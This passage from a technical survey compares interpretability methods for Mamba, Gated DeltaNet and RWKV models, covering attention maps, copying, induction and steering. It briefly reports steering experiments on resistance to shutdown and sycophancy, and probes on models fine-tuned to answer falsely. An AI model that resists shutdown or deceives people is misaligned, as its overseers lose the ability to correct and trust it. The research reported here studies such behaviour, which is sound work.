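Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived these maps for the original Mamba in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. The number of maps is a practical difficulty because every channel has its own. Each layer of a small image model built from Mamba layers has 384 channels, while each layer of a transformer of similar size has three attention heads. The researchers therefore averaged the maps over channels before testing them as explanations.

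Ali and colleagues also plotted individual maps for a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters and a transformer of similar size. The two sets looked alike, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. But the plots used absolute values, so they couldn't show which entries were negative. The values were also rescaled to fill the colour range, and Ali and colleagues note that some columns that looked diffuse had little activity in practice.

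Most of their tests used image classifiers. They used the map to rank the parts of each image by relevance, blacked out between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the classifier's accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second.

The same three researchers extended the map in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*. Their first version covered only the recurrence, and the new one adds the short convolution, the activation function after it and the output gate, each written as a matrix that multiplies the map. They also derived versions for Mamba-2, Griffin and RWKV.

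The table shows accuracy averaged over the whole range of blacked-out pixels. "Rollout" multiplies the maps of successive layers to trace influence through the whole model. "Attribution" also uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

| Removed first | Method | First Mamba map | Extended Mamba map | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant (lower is better) | Raw weights | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
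| | Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| | Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant (higher is better) | Raw weights | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| | Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| | Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

The comparison between the two Mamba columns is more useful. Ali and colleagues caution against comparing different models this way, since one model may simply be more sensitive to black patches. Within Mamba, the extended map does better in every comparison.

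Most of the gain seems to come from the convolution and the gate. In a separate test of how well the map outlined the main object in an image, the full version classified 79.6 per cent of pixels correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.0 per cent without the convolution and 75.1 per cent without the gate, but only to 79.3 per cent without the activation function. On text, the extended map improved on the first by about 2 per cent when the researchers added the most relevant words first, and by 10 to 13 per cent when they removed the least relevant words first.

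These results support using the maps to explain a model's overall prediction. They give weaker support for using the maps in circuit analysis, which needs the map of a particular layer or head to be right. A combined map can rank the parts of the input well even if some of its component maps are misleading.

### Later tests

A map is faithful if it gives high weight to the tokens the model used. Two later studies compared Ali and colleagues' first maps with other methods and reached rather different rankings.

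In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) distributed the model's output score backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant. They tested the resulting word rankings by removing words from texts, from most to least relevant and in reverse, and taking the difference between the two results, so a random ranking scores about zero. With a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters, their method scored 1.16 on film reviews, compared with 0.34 for the gradient-based version of the first map. On short biographies, the scores were 7.08 and 5.33.

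MambaLRP treats the decays, keys and queries as constants when it passes relevance back through the recurrence, much as the implicit attention matrix does. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues stopped treating them as constants, their score on film reviews fell from 1.98 to 0.58. The weaknesses of the first maps therefore more likely came from the parts of the layer they left out and the way they combined layers than from the unrolling itself.

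In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) tested the maps of single layers on a task with a known answer. They trained models of 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so a correct map should show a diagonal stripe linking each copied token to its source. The table gives each method's average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First map (Ali and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
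| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not defined |
| LaTIM, length of contribution | 0.41 | 0.86 |

MambaLRP was the best method at ranking words by their relevance to a prediction, but the worst at showing where a layer copies from. The copying test assumes that the chosen layer copies directly from the source token. If a model moved the information in two steps, a faithful map of either step could score badly.

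LaTIM computes the full vector that each earlier token adds to the layer's output, including the effects of the value, gate and output matrix, and measures its length. A large weight on a tiny value therefore counts for little. The result is approximate, because the activation function after the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens in a way that can't be split exactly into a sum of separate contributions. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. Retraining the model without that function removed the error and hardly changed its translation quality.

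Pitorro and Treviso asked Mamba-2 to retrieve one of several passkeys from a long text, and the model sometimes returned the wrong number. LaTIM's map showed that the model did not consistently focus on the right passkey. The first map often pointed to misleading tokens and did not reveal this problem.

More recently, *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) beat MambaLRP on image classifiers, with separate rules for what enters the recurrent memory and what persists in it. None of these studies tested Gated DeltaNet. Mamba doesn't use the delta rule, so their results can't show how well any map handles erasure by that rule.

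### Tools for hybrid models

Researchers can already draw such maps for hybrids. TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers record and edit a model's internal activations, has a function called compute_effective_attention for the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. As of April 2026, TransformerLens' documentation of its *gated_delta_net module* gives this formula, in the notation used here:

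Mᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ) × βⱼ × αⱼ₊₁ × … × αᵢ

This map leaves out erasure. In the worked example, it gives the locker a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.64, and 0 instead of −0.48. It is the map of a Mamba-2 layer with an added write strength, and is approximately correct for Gated DeltaNet only when later keys barely overlap with earlier ones or later write strengths are small.

The documentation also warns that the function uses keys and queries recorded before the layer scales them to length 1. An unusually long query does little harm because it multiplies its whole row by the same factor. An unusually long key is worse because it inflates one token's weight relative to the others in the row. According to the documentation, the lengths are often roughly uniform in a trained model, which would keep this error small but would not correct for the missing erasure.

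A researcher can correct both problems using activations that the library already records. After scaling the keys and queries to length 1, take a token's key and multiply it by its write strength to get a vector r = βⱼkⱼ. For each later token *t*, replace r with

αₜ(r − βₜ(r·kₜ)kₜ)

The weight at position *i* is then r·qᵢ. TransformerLens also records what each head reads from its state, and multiplying the weights by the values should reproduce that record, up to a constant factor. The library exposes these intermediate activations only while the model processes a prompt. During generation, it exposes only the layer's input and output.

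Any such map has an entry for every pair of tokens. At a million tokens, that is about half a trillion weights per head, so the documentation recommends the function only for short sequences.

Attention maps are easier to compute for hybrids that use Mamba-2, because it has no delta rule. The formula in TransformerLens' *mamba2 module* has the same structure as the derivation above, with an option to include the step size that scales each write. The *Granite 4.0 Mamba-2 Interpretability Tool* shows maps for the 28 Mamba-2 layers of an IBM Granite model beside the attention patterns of its four attention layers.

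*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses maps to compare the attention and DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next. It reports that attention layers draw on more distant tokens than DeltaNet layers, and that even DeltaNet layers far apart in the network focus on similar tokens. A map that leaves out erasure would tend to exaggerate the weight of older tokens, because more later writes could have erased them. This error would make the DeltaNet layers' reach look longer, so it would be unlikely to explain why it appears shorter.

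Others avoid the problem by studying only the attention layers. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) examines how Qwen3.5-4B finds small details in images. It covers all 128 of the model's attention heads because these attend to every image token directly. This is a sensible way to find heads that attend to the right part of the image, but it leaves out 24 of the model's 32 layers.

### Which circuit concepts carry over

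Researchers usually analyse an attention head by asking what it matches on and what it copies. The question of what a head copies also applies well to recurrent heads with a matrix state, because their output is still a sum of values. A researcher can trace one value into the residual stream, or subtract one token's contribution and see what changes. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) uses the term "mixing heads" for both attention heads and recurrent heads.

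Analysis of what a head matches on carries over less completely to recurrent layers. In an attention layer, the score between two positions, before softmax, depends only on the query at one and the key at the other. Mamba-2 multiplies this score by the decays in between, which changes the strength of a match but not what counts as one. In Gated DeltaNet, the tokens in between can also change the direction of the stored key, so the same query and key might match strongly in one text, not at all in another, and negatively in a third. The weights that produce queries and keys are still worth studying, but they show only what the head would match on if no later write interfered.

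RecurrentGemma's state is a vector and has no keys. A researcher can still calculate an attention map for each channel, but the map's weights don't reflect any match between tokens.

A column also may not stand for a single token, because the short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens. Pitorro and Treviso allowed for this in their copying test by counting the diagonals on either side of the main one as correct too.

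Finally, each row of a map shows only what one query retrieved. Even if "green" has a weight near zero throughout a paragraph, the state may contain it, and a closing question about Ana's locker could retrieve it.

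## Do recurrent layers copy text and form induction heads?

A recurrent state can hold a fact for many tokens before a query retrieves it. Verbatim copying is the hardest test of this because the model has to keep everything it reads. Predicting a surname from its earlier appearance requires much less copying. Transformers do this with induction heads, and recurrent layers can usually do it too, often by fitting the same two steps into one layer.

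### How much text a fixed-size state can reproduce

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying by counting. Suppose a model reads a string of tokens and then has to write it out again. Once it has read the whole string, everything it writes depends on its state. If two different strings lead to the same state, the model writes the same thing for both and gets at least one of them wrong. A state of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible settings, and a vocabulary of *D* tokens allows Dᴸ strings of length *L*. The share of strings that the model can copy is therefore at most

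2ᵇ / Dᴸ

A 10-bit state, for example, can take 1,024 values. There are 17,576 three-letter strings, so a model with this state can copy at most 6 per cent of them. To copy half of all strings of length L from an alphabet of D letters, a model needs at least L log₂ D − 1 bits of state, which grows in proportion to L.

Recall has a similar limit, because a model that may be asked about any pair must store all of them. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) proves that the state must grow in proportion to the number of pairs multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It also shows that a simplified Mamba layer needs only a constant multiple of this minimum.

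The counting argument applies to every recurrent design, however its layers write to their state. It doesn't apply to hybrids, because their KV caches grow with the text. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) varied the number of attention layers in a four-layer model that read 32-token sequences. The model could recall 7 items with one attention layer and 10 with two. Adding more attention layers didn't increase recall further.

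The counting limit is high for a large model. The state of one MiniMax-Text-01 recurrent layer holds about a million numbers, which at 16 bits each could in principle encode about a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Trained models store far less than this, and every architecture in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* used less than 0.1 per cent of its theoretical capacity. So when a recurrent model fails to copy something, the size of its state is often not the reason.

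### What early Mamba models could copy

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers. When trained on strings of at most 50 letters, all the models learned to copy strings of that length. On longer test strings, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. A transformer with a positional encoding designed for the task stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

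A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, which fit in forty-five 32-bit numbers. Mamba's state is far larger than that, so the counting limit can't explain a failure just above 50 letters. More likely, Mamba had learned a procedure that worked only for the string lengths in its training data.

The transformer seems to have learned a longer version of induction, in which it matched the last few letters with their earlier occurrence and copied the letter that followed. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by repeating sequences of letters within the strings. Repeats of up to four letters had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy dropped once they reached five, which is consistent with the model matching on about five letters.

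They also varied the order of a lookup task. In one version, the model read a long string, then a short piece of it, and had to continue the string from that piece. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the short piece came first, Mamba handled longer strings perfectly, because it could keep the piece in its state and ignore everything that didn't match.

The same gap appeared in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. They gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model beat a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, even though Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Mamba's copying also depended more on the text being compressible. When the researchers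 shuffled the words of 300-token passages, even the largest Mamba model copied none of them correctly.

Some of this early gap came from how researchers trained and shaped the models. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, repeated the copying task and found that Mamba succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates. The shape of the model also mattered a great deal:

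| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Strings copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

A wider Mamba has a larger state in each layer, while a deeper one spreads its state over more layers. Better starting weights also help. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) greatly improved both copying and recall by setting the weights so that each state-space layer begins training close to linear attention. Hybrids may also handle unfamiliar lengths better than pure transformers or pure Mamba models, as they did in the synthetic tests of *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026).

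### Following a key through two layers

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used transplants to study how models copy, because accuracy on a copying task doesn't show this. The task was associative recall, in which a model might read "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then see "C" again and have to answer "3". Here "C" is the key, "3" is the value, and the final "C" is the query token.

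A transformer needs two attention layers for this, as it does for "Orla Venn". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the value and the query token initially share no information, so an earlier layer has to link "3" to "C" before a search for "C" can find "3".

Arora and colleagues trained small two-layer models on lists of 32 pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They trained many versions of each architecture, varying the width and the learning rate. For each test list they then did three things:

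1. They ran the model normally and recorded its internal vectors.
2. They replaced the key that the question was about with a different token and ran the model again. The probability of the right answer usually fell to a few per cent.
3. They repeated the corrupted run but copied in one vector from the normal run, at the point between the two layers, to see whether the right answer came back.

The position at which the transplant restores the answer shows what the first layer has done. If the transplant works at the value token, the first layer has attached the key to its value and the second layer still has to find the pair, which is induction. If it works at the query token, the first layer has already moved the answer to the end of the list, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. If it works at the key token, the first layer has not yet moved the information, and the second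 layer performs the whole task.

The table shows the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for models of width 256.

| Architecture | Normal run | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
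| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear-attention layers, achieved its best score of 98.9 per cent at width 128. Hyena uses long convolutions. Two other designs, H3 and BaseConv, hardly learned the task.

Attention and Based recovered completely at the value token and not at all at the query token, while Mamba and DeltaNet did the reverse. A Mamba model of width 32 was an exception because its second layer did the whole task. Results from single-layer models were consistent with this split. One-layer Mamba answered 96 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the two-layer version, while attention and Based failed with one layer.

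But "direct retrieval" means only that retrieval is complete by the end of the first layer. Based has its convolution in one layer and its linear attention in the next, so a transplant between layers can detect the information after the first step. A Mamba layer contains both a convolution and a recurrent state. If Mamba performed the same two steps inside one layer, this test would miss the first.

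### How the short convolution joins key and value

Arora and colleagues shortened Mamba's convolution, which normally covers four tokens. Mamba still learned associative recall when the convolution covered three or two tokens, but failed when it covered only the current token or was removed. A convolution must cover at least two tokens to mix a value with the key just before it.

Koren and colleagues worked out from trained weights what such a layer computes. They used a stripped-down Mamba with no gates, decay or activation functions, which makes it linear attention with a two-token convolution in front. The layer makes two copies of each token's vector, and the convolution shifts one of them along by one position. Each position then holds both the previous token xₛ₋₁ and the current token xₛ. The layer uses the previous token as the key and the current token as the value. The query comes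 from the current token as well. Leaving out the learned projections, the output is

oₜ = Σₛ xₛ (xₛ₋₁·xₜ)

In the "Orla Venn" example, the layer stores "Venn" under the key "Orla" and retrieves it when "Orla" appears again. The convolution performs the same function as the transformer's earlier head, and the state performs that of the induction head.

Many different weight matrices produce the same result, so Koren and colleagues looked for this circuit in products of the matrices, which stay the same across all those versions, rather than in the individual matrices. In the trained model, queries matched only stored previous tokens, and outputs contained only stored current tokens, almost exactly as the formula requires. Removing the convolution made recall fail completely.

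Arora and colleagues tested ordinary Mamba models by transplanting the output of the convolution alone. Of the ten models that had learned the task reasonably well, one carried the key's information to the value token, as a transformer does. The other nine carried it to the token after the value, which is the next key in the list. In "A 2 C 3", the link between "A" and "2" would form at "C". A four-token filter at "C" covers "A" and "2", so it can pass the whole pair to the state. A two-token filter at "C" would miss "A", so a model with that filter must form the link at the value, as in Koren and colleagues' version.

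A researcher who transplants vectors only at the value token, which is the right place in a transformer, would find no effect in most of these Mamba models and might wrongly conclude that they don't use induction.

### When the key and value are not adjacent

In real text, the parts of a fact are rarely side by side. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the model has to link "chicken" with "John". A short filter with fixed weights isn't much use when the distance between them varies.

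They therefore built a second task from a random grammar with nested phrases. Each phrase ends with a head token, and the model must identify which head a given token belongs to. The distance between a token and its head varies from phrase to phrase. Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture, again mostly by direct retrieval.

This time Mamba also learned the task without its convolution, reaching 93.4 per cent at width 256, compared with 92.2 for Based. The transplants now worked mainly at the value token, so Mamba had switched to two-layer induction, with the first layer's recurrent state carrying the key to the value. This is good evidence that a recurrent layer can perform either step. The effect of removing the convolution therefore depends on the task, even within one architecture.

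The scores on the grammar task call for some caution, though, because the task has only 20 different tokens and some pairings are more common than others. A model can therefore often guess well from what it memorised in training. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training. The attention model scored 95.6 per cent on familiar pairs and 68.1 per cent on the withheld ones.

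### Does recall depend on the convolution?

Okpekpe and Orvieto disagree with Arora and colleagues about simple recall. They trained one-layer models on lists with several questions each and searched carefully for the best learning rate. Mamba scored 99 per cent with its convolution and 98 per cent without it. One-layer attention scored 2 per cent, but adding a convolution to just the keys or just the values raised it to 99. So a convolution can supply the missing step for attention too, but Mamba apparently has another way to do it.

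A single layer that only adds to its state needs a convolution, decay or information about position to record which value goes with which key. Without any of these, each write depends on one token, and the state is the sum of the writes. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "A 2 C 3" and "A 3 C 2" leave the same state, which doesn't show which value belongs to "A". This is why Koren and colleagues' simplified layer had to fail without its convolution.

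In the full Mamba layer, each token also sets how fast the entries of the state decay, so "A" can leave a different trace in the state when "2" follows it than when "3" does. The layer could in principle learn to use this difference to store the pair. Okpekpe and Orvieto showed that the recurrence is enough, but did not trace how it stores the pairs.

It is less clear why Arora and colleagues' models failed where these succeeded. Both groups tried a range of learning rates, so that probably doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that Arora and colleagues trained with one question per list, which gives the model much less feedback than asking several would.

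Boesch and Wee's test is the most relevant to Qwen3-Next because it included Gated DeltaNet. They trained very small one-layer models to recall 32 pairs and gave every design a state of 1,024 numbers. With the same learning rate for every design, Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.8 per cent without a short convolution and 98.3 per cent with one. The convolution raised their version of Mamba-2 from 15.1 to 59.2 per cent.

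Tuning the learning rate narrowed the gap for Gated DeltaNet, which then reached 87.0 per cent without the convolution and 99.9 per cent with it. Mamba-2 without the convolution never exceeded 17.2 per cent. These results fit the argument about order. Mamba-2's single decay rate per head leaves little room to record which value followed which key, while the delta rule can store much more specific information about each token.

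Some of the convolution's benefit may come from the form of the task. Boesch and Wee's models fill in a blank that follows each queried key, so the convolution can also carry the key forward to the blank. To check that the models were reading the lists, Boesch and Wee shuffled which value went with which key after training and counted how often a model still gave the old value. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution did so no more often than chance.

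Once a model has the convolution, the delta rule improves recall only slightly on this task. In a design based on RWKV-7, recall was 99.2 per cent with a delta-rule update and 95.8 per cent with decay alone. Every design solved the task in wider models with larger states, so these differences apply only when memory is limited.

The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 also have a short convolution, so each layer alone has the parts needed for induction. But Boesch and Wee's models had about 29,000 parameters and no attention layers. In a large hybrid, the attention layers might well learn to perform induction instead.

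### Removing channels from pretrained models

Evidence from larger models is less precise. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested four transformers and three models with recurrent layers: Mamba (130 million parameters), Falcon-Mamba (7 billion) and RecurrentGemma (9 billion). Each prompt repeated one random token many times, with other random tokens in between, and ended with the repeated token. All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier in the prompt. The tokens were random, so this preference could come only from the prompt.

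Bajaj and colleagues then removed parts of each model. In the transformers, they removed between 1 and 100 of the heads with the strongest induction patterns, or the same number of randomly chosen heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, removing induction heads reduced the preference more than removing random heads did.

Recurrent layers have no such patterns to rank, so the researchers instead used gradients to estimate how much each channel contributed to the probability of the right token. They then removed the 1, 5 or 10 per cent of channels with the highest estimates. The table gives the resulting fall in recall, in per cent. A negative number means recall rose.

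| Model | Channels removed | Highest-scoring channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1% | 67.8 | −91.7 |
| | 5% | 98.4 | 6.2 |
| | 10% | 94.2 | 58.3 |
| Falcon-Mamba | 1% | 11.2 | 35.7 |
| | 5% | 92.6 | 11.0 |
| | 10% | 90.4 | 38.5 |
| RecurrentGemma | 1% | −17.2 | 9.6 |
| | 5% | 68.2 | 43.2 |
| | 10% | 96.9 | 58.9 |

The 5 per cent rows are the most informative, because the results at 1 per cent conflict and at 10 per cent even removing random channels does a lot of damage. At 5 per cent, removing the selected channels in Mamba and Falcon-Mamba eliminated nearly all recall, while removing random channels did little. RecurrentGemma is harder to interpret because it also has attention layers, which could do some of the copying.

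These channels clearly matter for copying, but they may also matter for many other abilities. Bajaj and colleagues chose them for their effect on the right answer, so removing them would be expected to do more harm than removing random ones. A stronger test would also check that removing them leaves an unrelated ability intact. The researchers say that the channels are not a one-to-one equivalent of induction heads. Readers also can't tell whether removal does more damage in the transformers or the recurrent models, because the paper reports the transformer results as changes in probability and the recurrent results as percentages.

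*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It compares Mamba's recurrent states at matching points in a repeated sequence and finds that they are very similar, and more so after more repetitions. But two states could be similar simply because the last few tokens were the same, whether or not the model copies anything.

### Three meanings of induction

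Disagreements about whether Mamba "does induction" are partly about what "induction" means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes between induction behaviour, the circuit that produces it, and the induction head within that circuit.

Induction as a behaviour means predicting that a token will be followed by whatever followed it before. Bajaj and colleagues use prompts to show that recurrent models also do this, although less reliably when they have a lot to remember. Researchers can test for the behaviour using only a model's outputs.

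The induction algorithm links each token to a later position, then searches those links for the current token. Most of the small models described here also use this algorithm, but they carry it out with different parts than transformers do. In a Mamba layer, the convolution usually performs the first step and the state performs the second. A researcher would therefore disable the first step by narrowing the convolution to one token instead of removing an attention head. A model's outputs alone can't establish that it uses this algorithm, since one-layer Mamba can recall pairs without a convolution.

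The training curve isn't a reliable sign of which algorithm a model has learned either. In transformers, induction heads tend to form suddenly, as prediction error drops sharply. Okpekpe and Orvieto saw a similar bump in the error curves of one-layer Mamba and one-layer attention, though only Mamba learned the task.

Strictly, an induction head is an attention head with a particular attention pattern, so the term does not apply directly to recurrent layers. In the original Mamba, all channels of a layer share the same key and query at each token, so no separate head can specialise in matching. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet do have separate heads, and a researcher could look for a diagonal stripe in their implicit attention maps. The stripe might be one position later than in a transformer if the layer forms its links at the next key. Bick and colleagues found a related division of work in pretrained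 recurrent models, which they describe using the terms "gather" and "aggregate" heads.

Hybrids can have induction heads in the strict sense because they have attention layers. Lieber and colleagues found some in a hybrid they trained while developing Jamba. So when a hybrid correctly completes a repeated string, the copying could have happened in an attention head, a recurrent layer or both.

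## Which other transformer findings hold in Mamba and RWKV?

Besides explaining copying in transformers, researchers have read the models' developing predictions from their middle layers, changed their behaviour by adding vectors to their activations, and traced how they recall facts from training, such as which sport Michael Jordan played. In 2024, several groups tried to repeat this work in recurrent models, mostly Mamba. Methods that act only on the residual stream carried over almost unchanged, but those that follow information from one token to another needed adapting, and their results differ more from those in transformers.

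### Reading predictions from middle layers

A model normally converts its residual stream into token probabilities only after the last layer. The "logit lens" applies this final step to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The "tuned lens" first applies a simple map, learned separately for each layer, to bring the result close to the model's final prediction.

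In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and for an RWKV-4 model with 3 billion. In both families, as in transformers, the lenses' predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, and the tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

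A lens needs only a residual stream, so it should also work in hybrids. It shows the layer by which a prediction becomes readable, but not whether the information came from a recurrent state, an attention layer or the model's weights.

### Steering with added vectors

To build a steering vector, researchers average a model's internal vectors over responses that show some behaviour and subtract the average over responses that show the opposite. They then add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues tried this with multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and resistance to being shut down.

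Steering worked best in the middle layers, but its effects were modest. In Mamba, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. In a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 model, the effects on some behaviours were smaller than in Llama 2, though more consistent across layers. These figures come from the best layer for each setting, so steering at a layer chosen in advance would probably have a smaller effect.

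Paulo and colleagues also computed steering vectors from the recurrent states, and adding these to the state changed both models' answers. Steering the state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state. In one example, a single addition to RWKV-5's state just before its answer made the model write a story in French.

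*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* steers models by multiplying existing activations by a constant instead of adding a vector. Across seven models and six benchmarks, this raised scores by 8.27 per cent on average, with settings tuned only on general text. The paper attributes the gain to relieving a bottleneck in which a few parts of a layer carry most of the information. But in the small Mamba model it studied most closely, its procedure selected 668 of 768 candidate parts. The scaling may well help, but with so many parts selected, its success is weak evidence for a narrow bottleneck. It is also unsurprising that disturbing those parts raised the model's perplexity on capital cities from 40 to 231.

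*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) edits individual writes to the state using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity by combining a few patterns at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern, or feature, stands for one concept. In *WriteSAE*, every pattern is an outer product of two vectors, the same form as a single write, so it can replace a write.

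Young tested replacing memory writes with learned patterns in Gated DeltaNet heads of the hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B, using one head in each of three layers. Replacing a write with its best-matching pattern kept the final prediction closer to the original than deleting the write did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the figure was 88.1 per cent. However, a replacement can do better than deletion and still change the prediction considerably. In one of the Qwen3.5 layers, the median deviation from the original prediction was 0.40 with the learned pattern, 1.09 after deletion and 2.02 with a random pattern. In another, it was 2.07 with the learned pattern and 2.82 after deletion. At a head in the larger Qwen3.5-4B, replacement did no better than chance. Different training runs also produced almost entirely different patterns, so a single pattern is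 probably not a basic unit of the model's memory.

The edits did steer the model strongly when Young wrote a chosen pattern into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the usual strength. Tokens the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third of them. The same kind of edit failed in Mamba-2.

Young also gives a formula for predicting how much an edit will change a token's score. It multiplies the decay since the edit, the match between the pattern and the later query, and the match between the pattern and the token's output vector. The formula leaves out erasure, so it works best when later keys barely overlap with the edited one.

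### Finding knowledge that a model doesn't state

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned 11 versions of Mamba, each on a different type of question. Each version gave true answers when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and systematically false ones when it mentioned "Bob". The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers on the residual stream, to identify the truth on easy questions that mentioned Alice. They tested the probes on hard questions that mentioned Bob.

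The best type of probe averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the matching transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 0.98 on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but about 0.5 on modular arithmetic and squaring. Mamba scored only 0.59 on the hard modular problems with Alice, so it probably had little knowledge for the probe to find. Mamba scored 0.77 on squaring, so the probe missed something the model could compute.

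### Where Mamba recalls facts

Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", a transformer typically recalls the answer in two stages. Feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers first add facts about Jordan to the residual stream at the last token of his name. Attention in later layers then moves the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used transplants to test whether the same happens in Mamba-2.8B. They ran one prompt about Jordan and another about Pelé, then copied single vectors from the first run into the second. They measured the effect on the probability *p* of "basketball" as

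(p after transplant − p in Pelé run) / (p in Jordan run − p in Pelé run)

Averaged over 400 facts, the transplant had a strong effect at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. At the end of the prompt, the effect was negligible up to layer 46 and then rose to 1, which means that the transplant fully restored the answer. This matches the pattern in transformers.

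The division of work within layers matches transformers less closely. In factual recall, the outputs of Mamba's recurrence mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, much as attention does in transformers. But Sharma and colleagues found no part of the layer that mattered only at the subject, where a transformer uses its feed-forward networks. This may be because Mamba has no separate feed-forward networks. Jamba and Qwen3-Next do, so their factual recall could look more like a transformer's.

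Sharma and colleagues also edited facts by changing a single weight matrix, for instance to make the model name England instead of France as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. They checked that each edit still worked under rewording and left related facts unchanged. Edits worked in many early and middle layers, and worked best in the matrix that produces the layer's output. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the matrix stored the original fact. Earlier work on transformers found that the best places to edit are often not the ones that transplants identify.

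The model also resembles a transformer in how it extracts a fact from the vector for a subject. For 10 of 26 types of fact, such as a country's capital, a linear map estimated from five examples reproduced more than half of the model's answers. The same was true of 11 types in the transformer Pythia.

### Blocking information between tokens

In a transformer, a researcher can stop one token from attending to another and see whether the answer changes. Sharma and colleagues found this hard in Mamba because the convolution and the activation function after it mix tokens before they reach the state. Instead, they hid a token from all later tokens at once.

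Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, blocked links between tokens by setting entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero in nine consecutive layers. They used 672 facts that every model in their main comparison had answered correctly, and cut the links from different parts of the prompt to its last token.

| Part of the prompt hidden from the last token | GPT-2 (transformer) | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
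|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | matters in later middle layers | same | same |
| Words stating the relation | matter most in early layers | matter in late layers | matter in late layers |
| First token | matters | little effect | little effect |
| Last token itself | little effect | strong effect in late layers | little effect |

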